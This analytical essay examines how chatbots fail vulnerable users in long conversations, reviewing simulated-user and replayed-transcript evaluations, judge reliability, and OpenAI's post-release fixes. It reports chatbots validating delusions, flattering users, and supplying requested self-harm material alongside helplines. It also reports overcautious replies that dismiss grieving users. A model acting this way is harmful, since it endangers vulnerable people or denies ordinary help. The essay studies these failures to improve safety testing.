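Repeated attempts alone can't explain these figures. If every reply had an independent 90% chance of being safe, a user who received 51 replies would almost certainly get an unsafe one, but the 51st would still be safe 90% of the time. Something about the earlier conversation must have changed the later replies.

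Training is one possible cause, since developers mostly train models to be safe in short exchanges, with few examples of refusing something for the fiftieth time. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's statement, but it is hard for outsiders to test because they would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the length of their safety examples.

The model may also imitate its own earlier replies, so that each agreement makes another more likely, as in a delusional spiral. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. This fits the idea that the model imitates itself, although a user can still pursue a harmful aim through messages that a classifier rates as harmless.

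In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. In about 500 simulated conversations, they found the first seriously concerning reply, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer too, and the difference lasted for all five exchanges they followed. But it averaged only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and some of it may have come from the simulated user, who was now answering a calmer chatbot.

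Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models excerpts from real conversations and varied how many earlier messages came before them. After adjusting for how often the chatbot had already shown each behaviour, they found that another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which models discouraged harm by about the same amount, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

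A third theory is that early context fades, so a warning or disclosure from 200 messages ago has little influence on the next reply. Salmani and Lewis cite research showing that models use information unevenly across long texts, but they didn't test whether this makes replies unsafe. The theory can't easily explain one of Moore and colleagues' results. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the conversation included 350 more earlier messages. The suicidal thoughts were in the recent part of the conversation in both versions, so the models didn't need information from much earlier.

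### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

To build a simulated user, researchers, preferably working with clinicians, write a description of a person and give it to a language model as instructions. The model then has a conversation with the chatbot as that person. Another model, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies against written definitions of good and bad behaviour.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their version SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve or help with something risky, reassure them, become close to them, play down their symptoms, or treat suffering or mania as admirable.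 The users never asked directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot couldn't pass just by recognising a forbidden request.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. In each one, it tried to draw out a harmful reply and stopped when it judged that it had succeeded or after ten exchanges. Two Claude models then scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental health safety, such as whether a chatbot reinforced false beliefs, encouraged dependence or responded badly to self-harm.

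Among users with mental health conditions, chatbots behaved worst with those prone to psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. They behaved better with a mentally healthy user who wanted the same six things. The risk also depended on how a user's condition combined with what they wanted. It rose for users with OCD when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan, and for users with depression when they glorified suffering.

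The researchers' explanation is that ordinary support can worsen a particular illness. Someone with a passing worry may need to hear only once that the door is probably locked, but a person with OCD may ask again ten minutes later, and each reassurance can strengthen the habit of asking. A judge who saw only one of these replies might find nothing wrong with it.

xAI's Grok 4 had the worst average score for concerning behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, at 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concern, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the team repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still better than any competitor's, but the competitors' scores came from the original test, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

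Concerning behaviour generally increased over the ten exchanges, most steeply with psychosis and mania. In some conversations the chatbot behaved safely throughout. In others its behaviour worsened gradually, was bad almost from the start, or was bad for a while and then recovered.

The increase doesn't prove that length itself made the chatbots less safe, because the simulated users were working towards a failure and could press harder each time. When the researchers replaced the user's last message before a concerning reply with a calmer version, the chatbot's new reply was much safer.

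### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues used real conversations instead of inventing users. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. All came from the collection of transcripts that the Stanford-led team had already studied. The tested model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored that reply, then replaced it with the original before moving on to the user's next message.

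The chatbots in the original conversations had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 86.2% of the relevant replies. Among the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%, GPT-4o in 50.3% and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%.

The gap between GPT-4o and the original replies is surprising, because GPT-4o wrote most of the originals. Much of the gap probably comes from selection. If a model endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep only the messages where it did, the rate in the original replies is 100%, but running the same model again will give about 50%. ChatGPT's memory or system prompt could also have made the original replies worse. If so, the test underestimates how often such replies occur in the real product.

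In a replayed conversation, as in deployment simulation, the user can't react to the new model. A simulated user can respond to its replies, but may not respond as a real person would.

### Before and after a suicide plan

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested chatbots already in public use, including Replika and three characters on Character.AI. Their six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each appeared at two stages of a crisis, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, then with a definite plan. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

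A judge model marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopelessness or taking the place of professional care. A conversation counted as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five marks, although a single reply could receive several. Across both stages, the rate of high-intensity harm was 76.7% for Replika, between 85.0% and 92.5% for the Character.AI characters, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

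Some systems improved when the danger became more explicit. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% when the user had suicidal thoughts to 10.0% when the user had a plan, while Grok 4.3's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Testing only one stage would not have shown these changes.

Recognising a crisis wasn't enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised the risk properly in 85.0% of conversations but had a high-intensity harm rate of 82.5%. The companion apps often listened sympathetically but seldom referred people to crisis help. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reports a similar gap between spotting distress and directing people to help.

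Liao and colleagues also report that the Character.AI characters recognised risk much less often once a user had a plan. Their scoring may have exaggerated the drop. A conversation lost its "recognized" rating if the chatbot missed even one message about a plan or an attempt, and this rule applied mainly to the planning stage.

### From emergencies to ordinary distress

Other tests cover a wider range of users. VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots handle suicide risk, uses simulated users written by clinicians. They range from people in acute danger to people with no apparent risk, and some hint at their thoughts instead of stating them. Including people who aren't in danger lets testers check whether a chatbot treats ordinary sadness as an emergency.

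OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to include situations outside emergencies, such as everyday stress or supporting someone else. The simulated people include teenagers, adults and carers. According to an automated news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted scoring criteria. With an average of about four criteria per conversation, the standard for a good answer can depend on the situation.

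Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. It found that few recent models would endorse suicide, but many would still help with a task when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model might, for example, help write a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that newer models increasingly combined good and bad behaviour in the same reply, urging someone to seek support and then supplying the material they had asked for. A judge that checked only for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

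Despite their variety, these tests have mostly kept vulnerable users' conversations short.

| Test | User | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 simulated profiles | Up to 10 exchanges |
| Liao and colleagues | 6 simulated people at 2 stages of crisis | 20 turns |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users | About 20 messages on average |
| Moore and colleagues | Real messages from 18 people | Up to 20 messages, with 350 more in one comparison |
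| Salmani and Lewis | Simulated users pursuing a harmful request | About 100 messages |

The longest simulated conversations involved a user who wanted forbidden information, not one who was becoming deluded. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had settled into a stable pattern by about the fifteenth. The limit was a sensible way to save money, but the stable pattern may also mean that the simulated users had stopped producing anything new. By comparison, Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words.

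### Would a real person write that?

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate how realistic the simulated users' messages were. The doctors considered 80% at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. But they read one exchange at a time, and a conversation can be implausible even if each message in it is plausible. The simulated users also had instructions to make the chatbot fail, which few people in a crisis try to do.

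According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce patterns in users' chats, not the conversations themselves. These patterns should help show how people phrase things and what they ask for, but are less likely to show how one person's thinking changes over three weeks.

A more direct check would be to give a model the first half of a real transcript, with the person's consent, have it write the user's next messages, and compare them with what the person wrote. For example, if real users calmed down after a sceptical reply but simulated users always pressed on, the simulation would overestimate how often conversations escalate.

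The chatbot in a test can be unrealistic too. Researchers usually reach a model through an interface for software developers, without the consumer app's system prompt, memory or extra safeguards. Transluce had access to both the developer interface and the apps, and found that the apps weren't generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

The best reason to trust these tests is that some of the same models do badly across different designs. Versions of Grok did worst in SIM-VAIL, which used simulated users, and had the highest rate of delusion-related behaviour in DelusionEval, which used real people. Another version did badly in Liao and colleagues' tests of live products. The versions differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but the results probably don't depend only on the peculiarities of simulated users.

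### Judges and clinicians

Most of these results also depend on automated judges. In SIM-VAIL, the same 27 doctors rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were. A doctor's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with another doctor's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's ratings therefore matched a doctor's about as well as another doctor's did, but the doctors didn't agree closely with each other.

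Random disagreement matters less when researchers average 90 conversations for each chatbot, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. Weilnhammer and colleagues found such a bias when they tried four models as judges. Each model judged its own replies more leniently than the other judges did.

Better instructions may help human raters agree. Clinicians who used VERA-MH's detailed scoring guide had a chance-corrected reliability of 0.77, although this statistic isn't directly comparable with the correlations in SIM-VAIL. Liao and colleagues did a weaker check, in which six experts approved the definitions of good and bad behaviour. The published validation doesn't compare the judge's marks with the experts' marks on the same conversations.

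In ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If good and bad behaviour were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

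The reported agreement rate would be much less impressive if failures were rare. Two raters who each labelled a random 5% of replies as harmful would agree on 90.5% of replies by chance (0.95² + 0.05²).

Judges' mistakes also matter more as models improve. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, a model that never reinforced delusions would appear to do so 2% of the time, the bottom of the range Transluce found for the newest models. The same error would add less than one percentage point to GPT-4o's rate. Automated judges can therefore identify a bad model much more reliably than rank several good ones.

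### A failure rate without a frequency

A high failure rate with simulated users doesn't show how often real users encounter the failure. In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced a delusion or mania in up to 36% of relevant simulated conversations. At that rate, the failure would occur in about 1 in 2,800 real conversations if 1 in 1,000 resembled the simulated ones, but in about 1 in 280,000 if only 1 in 100,000 did.

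Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", partly because 30 profiles can't represent every kind of patient. But their simulated users were trying to provoke failures, which could make the failure rate too high even for people with the same illness. Ten exchanges may also be too few for some failures to develop, which would make the rate too low. The rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for real use.

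Comparisons between models are more useful, because developers can test each model with the same simulated users. A developer deciding whether to release an update may need only this comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI could have checked whether HH was more likely than GG to endorse a delusion without knowing how many people prone to delusion used ChatGPT.

### People missing from the list

Simulation can reveal behaviour that testers didn't expect. Transluce identified half of its 14 target behaviours during the evaluation, including help with stories that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. During this work, a friend of Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, showed her some fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. She told Axios that such systems would "always" surprise people, and that testers should try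 to anticipate their failures.

Testers can also cover unexpected combinations with a manageable number of conversations. If SIM-VAIL had 15 vulnerabilities instead of five, and added four age groups and 20 languages, it would have 7,200 profiles (15 × 6 × 4 × 20). Running each profile three times would take 21,600 conversations per chatbot, fewer than half as many as Transluce ran in total. But every profile would still be a combination of items that somebody had listed, so a vulnerability left off the list would not appear in any of them.

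The SIM-VAIL profile closest to Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, is the healthy user included for comparison. Chatbots were safer with that user than with the vulnerable ones, but the tests did not include a three-week conversation about mathematics like the one Brooks had. A developer who saw the result might reasonably have concluded that someone like Brooks was at little risk.

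## Whether fixes made after release work

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in autumn 2025, after months of reports about suicides and delusions. The company's October 27 post with prevalence estimates also described how much the model had improved. More than 170 clinicians helped with the research, for example by writing ideal answers or rating replies.

### Three measurements of one update

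OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's replies in real conversations fell short of its guidelines. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and ran an automated grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The last column below shows how much failures fell, calculated from the automated scores. For example, a rise in the score from 27% to 92% means failures fell from 73% to 8%.

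| Area | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Fall in bad replies, clinicians | Automated score, before and after | Implied fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other measurements compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. This makes their result more puzzling, because GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o from the start, so the improvement over GPT-4o should look larger.

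The choice of conversations and graders probably matters more. OpenAI picked the difficult conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies. If it found them by looking for the August model's failures, almost any other model would have scored better on them, even one that was no safer overall. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model could score well and still give replies that a clinician might object to for reasons the guidelines don't mention.

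Disagreement among the clinicians could also make the improvement look smaller than it was. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each of them misjudged 15% of replies at random (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). If the true share of bad replies fell by 80%, from 50% to 10%, clinicians with that error rate would report a fall of only 56%, from 50% to 22%, because they would still mark 15% of the good replies as bad. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences over how to treat a frightened person. In that case there isn't always a correct answer, and a score of 92% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's view.

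The live-traffic estimate comes closest to what users experienced, but it covers only conversations that OpenAI's detector flagged. The detector may have missed calm people with elaborate false beliefs, and the training may have done little for them. The 65% fall for conversations about suicide and self-harm also coincided with other new safeguards, so retraining may have caused only part of it.

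Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 had improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025, praised its advice for specific conditions but found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT laboratory that had run the month-long trial with OpenAI also saw a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

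OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. A month later, Vasan's laboratory and Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Harrison Dupré reported in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* that the chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations typical of teenagers. Both results could be right, because the long-conversation results OpenAI charted came from users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and such requests are easier to recognise than the signs of an eating disorder.

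### Fewer bad replies and fewer harmed people

OpenAI estimated that roughly a million people a week write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans. It hasn't published the share of bad replies in live traffic, so the 2% starting rate used here is an assumption. If each person gets ten relevant replies, a 65% fall would lower the rate to 0.7% and the number of bad replies from 200,000 a week to 70,000. If bad replies occur at random, the number of people who get at least one would fall from about 183,000 to 68,000.

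If one terrible reply at the wrong moment can cause harm, the update protects the heaviest users least. Among people who each get 100 relevant replies instead of ten, the share who get at least one bad reply falls from 87% to 50%, a relative drop of 42%. A delusional spiral may work differently, because it takes many validating replies to build. If harm required three bad replies in a row, a 65% fall in bad replies would make any given run of three 96% less likely. The true benefit would be smaller, because a chatbot tends to repeat what it has already written, which makes bad replies cluster.

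OpenAI also counted every reply that did "not fully comply" with its guidelines equally, which could include both a slightly clumsy answer and one that confirms a delusion. If 90 of every 100 bad replies were minor and the update eliminated 65 of those, the reported reduction would be the same even though all ten serious ones remained.

There is much less evidence about what happened to people. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper The Observer, reports that the most extreme effects appeared to ease after OpenAI's changes but did not disappear, though it gives no count to support this. By April 2026, the Human Line Project had collected 376 reports of psychiatric emergencies involving various chatbots, up from almost 300 earlier in the year. People often come forward months after an episode, so the increase doesn't show that the fixes failed.

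### Remembering a warning

Starting a new chat, as Steven Adler advises, can break a spiral, but it may also lose the warning signs. Someone might describe suicidal thoughts on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask about medication. The question looks innocent without the earlier conversation, so the model has no reason to be careful.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover only self-harm and harm to others. As far as published accounts describe, Allan Brooks showed signs of neither during the three weeks he spent on his formula, so the notes would not have helped him.

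In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses "improved by" 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, related changes produced gains of 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI didn't publish the starting scores or explain whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If the model had responded safely half the time, a relative gain of 39% would bring it to about 70%, while a gain of 39 points would bring it to 89%. The relative gain would leave almost three times as many unsafe responses.

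OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. At most about one in six notes could have scored 1, the lowest grade, for accuracy. The errors were probably milder than that, but even a small one could matter. A nurse who asks about overdoses for work could end up with a note that describes her as suicidal, and then get evasive answers to ordinary questions.

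In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about most people, but the result is an average that a rare user like the nurse would hardly affect.

The summaries also reduce users' privacy, because ChatGPT keeps a record, separate from the original conversation, of some of the most sensitive things a person has written. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't specify how long, and its announcement doesn't explain whether users can read or correct them. Some people may confide less if they know about the summaries, which would make them harder to help.

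### Protecting teenagers

Clarke (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics* that OpenAI released its age-estimation software in January 2026. The software switches on extra protections for users who appear to be minors. Suppose 100,000 of every million users are minors and the software is right 90% of the time for all ages. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 90,000 adults as minors, so half of the users given the extra protections would be adults.

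OpenAI was planning at the same time to let adults have erotic conversations, which would make it more serious to mistake a child for an adult. The Pulitzer Center reports that the company's council of outside well-being experts opposed the plan, and that OpenAI initially decided to go ahead anyway.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers. It builds on the 2025 parental controls, which let parents link their account to their child's. Parents can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

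Each of these steps can fail. If 20% of teenagers in acute distress have a linked account, the software flags 80% of those and reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged cases, only about 14% of the teenagers' parents get an alert. The low share of linked accounts is the biggest limitation in this example. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that unlinked teenagers get the teen mode without parental notifications. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the organisation adds that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Adam Raine's parents thought ChatGPT was a homework helper, so they might not have seen a need to link accounts.

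Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch. In the pre-launch tests, some accounts were registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the organisation rated the product an "unacceptable risk", with failures in five key areas. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, safeguards that OpenAI had promised did not work as described. Chakarian reports that the suicide safeguards failed to alert parents.

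An alert that never arrives is stronger evidence against the alert system than a low score from an automated judge would be, because a parent either gets a message or doesn't. The software may have missed the danger, reviewers may have dismissed it, or the message may not have been delivered, and each fault would need a different fix. Tests with a limited number of accounts can't show how often real alerts fail, and accounts registered with a teenager's age don't test whether the software can detect a child who claims to be 25.

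The companies had disputed earlier ratings from Common Sense Media, which in November 2025 called ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers' mental health support. Education Week (2025) quotes a reply, apparently from OpenAI, that the assessment overlooked safeguards including crisis hotlines, break reminders and "industry-leading parental notifications". Those notifications then did badly in the 2026 tests. Meta objected that the tests of its chatbot predated important updates. Outside testers often face this objection because companies can change a product faster than anyone can assess it.

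### People who read the flagged chats

Many users assume that someone at the company will notice if a conversation becomes dangerous. Adler told Fortune (2025) that people hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases", but that these safety nets seem to have failed Brooks.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how review should work. Software flags a conversation, then trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, act on it or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It allows that a user may not mention a target, a method and a time, which is relevant after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

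Reviewers have fewer options when an adult is a danger only to himself. The policy describes offering crisis resources and encouraging him to seek help, which ChatGPT can do without a reviewer. OpenAI announced that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify. This may help people who plan ahead, but someone with paranoid delusions may trust only the chatbot.

The number of conversations is an even bigger problem. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes reviewing each case would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. A Pulitzer Center article describes the team that reads ChatGPT's most disturbing messages as overwhelmed.

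Privacy is another objection to hiring thousands more people to read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people already read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of readers in the hundreds. A user in crisis may object to being read by anyone, whether the reader's job is to improve the models or to help.

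OpenAI has said it eventually wants to encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. That would protect most users' privacy, but it could make it harder to find dangerous conversations the software misses, because someone has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to find them.

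### What the fixes cost

OpenAI meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o, but some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. The protests were so fierce that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and some users held a funeral.

People deeply attached to one model are also a rare user type, and withdrawing it may hurt them, as the distress of Replika's users had suggested five years earlier. If just one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had depended on GPT-4o, that would have been 900,000 people. Retiring the model was probably right, because keeping it would have exposed others to its sycophancy. But a company could give attached users plenty of notice and watch for signs of crisis afterwards.

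Caution can also harm people who were never in danger. A widower who wants to talk about his wife may feel dismissed if every answer ends with a helpline number. A company that measures only unsafe replies could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss grief, so it needs to count unnecessary refusals too.

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since its "Code Orange" memo later that month set a target for daily users. Users can now choose a personality such as "quirky" or "friendly". A safety improvement can justify loosening some restrictions, but the 65% to 80% improvement applied to the model OpenAI had measured, so a friendlier version would need new measurements.

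### What the law requires

New York and California have laws aimed at some of these failures. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that operate AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a similar duty. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people injured by a violation sue.

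From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in crisis, if detection improved or if there were more false alarms. Both laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot could comply with their crisis rules and still persuade a user of a delusion, such as that he had invented a levitation beam.

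In Europe, privacy law also affects human review. Constantin notes that the European Union's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting personal data must tell people about it.

### Do the repairs converge?

The optimistic view is that each round of repairs makes chatbots safer for the groups that companies know about, until few failures remain. Transluce's results fit this view, since the newest models reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o. So does a study by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, who tested five models with a simulated user whose delusions grew worse. Pulitzer Center reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation became more disturbing, apparently because the longer conversation gave them more evidence that the user was in trouble.

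The other models in the study, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, consistently validated the delusions. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls thinks the new version is safer. But one company's fix doesn't protect people who use another company's chatbot, and someone who finds GPT-5 cold can switch to Grok.

A more pessimistic view is that every new product, feature or group of users brings failures that nobody has looked for. When OpenAI launched Sora, its video-making app, Common Sense Media found that it would make light-hearted videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The app offered no crisis resources and sent parents no alerts, although OpenAI already had both in ChatGPT. Fixes may also be narrow. Common Sense Media (2025) found that leading chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still missed other conditions that affect young people.

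David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and made a broader version of this argument in The Atlantic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that finding problems through trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as systems become more capable. One of his examples was a breach of another company's computer systems. Although that is very different from a delusional spiral, the reasoning applies to both if a company learns of a failure only after it has happened. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

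Both views could be partly right. Suppose chatbots harm 100 people in some period, each round of repairs removes 65% of existing cases, and new products then add 20. The total falls to 55, then 39, then 34, and settles near 31. Known failures keep shrinking, as the optimists expect, but new ones keep the total well above zero. If new products added 40 cases each round, the total would settle near 62 at the same repair rate. Because repairs only shorten how long cases last, better testing before release would be needed to reduce the number of new ones.

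To show that known groups of users are getting safer, a company would need to run the same tests on every release, keep those tests out of training, and track failures in live traffic using the same definitions. OpenAI has warned that its measurements may not be comparable over time because its tools will change. It could largely solve this by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations whenever it changes detectors.

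To find out whether new products keep causing new kinds of rare failure, researchers would need a dated record of each kind. It should include when the feature launched, when the company noticed the problem and how many people had been affected by then. If companies found fewer new failures per launch while their audiences grew, the pessimistic view would look weaker. The record would also have to include how hard each company had searched, because a company that stopped looking would also find fewer failures.
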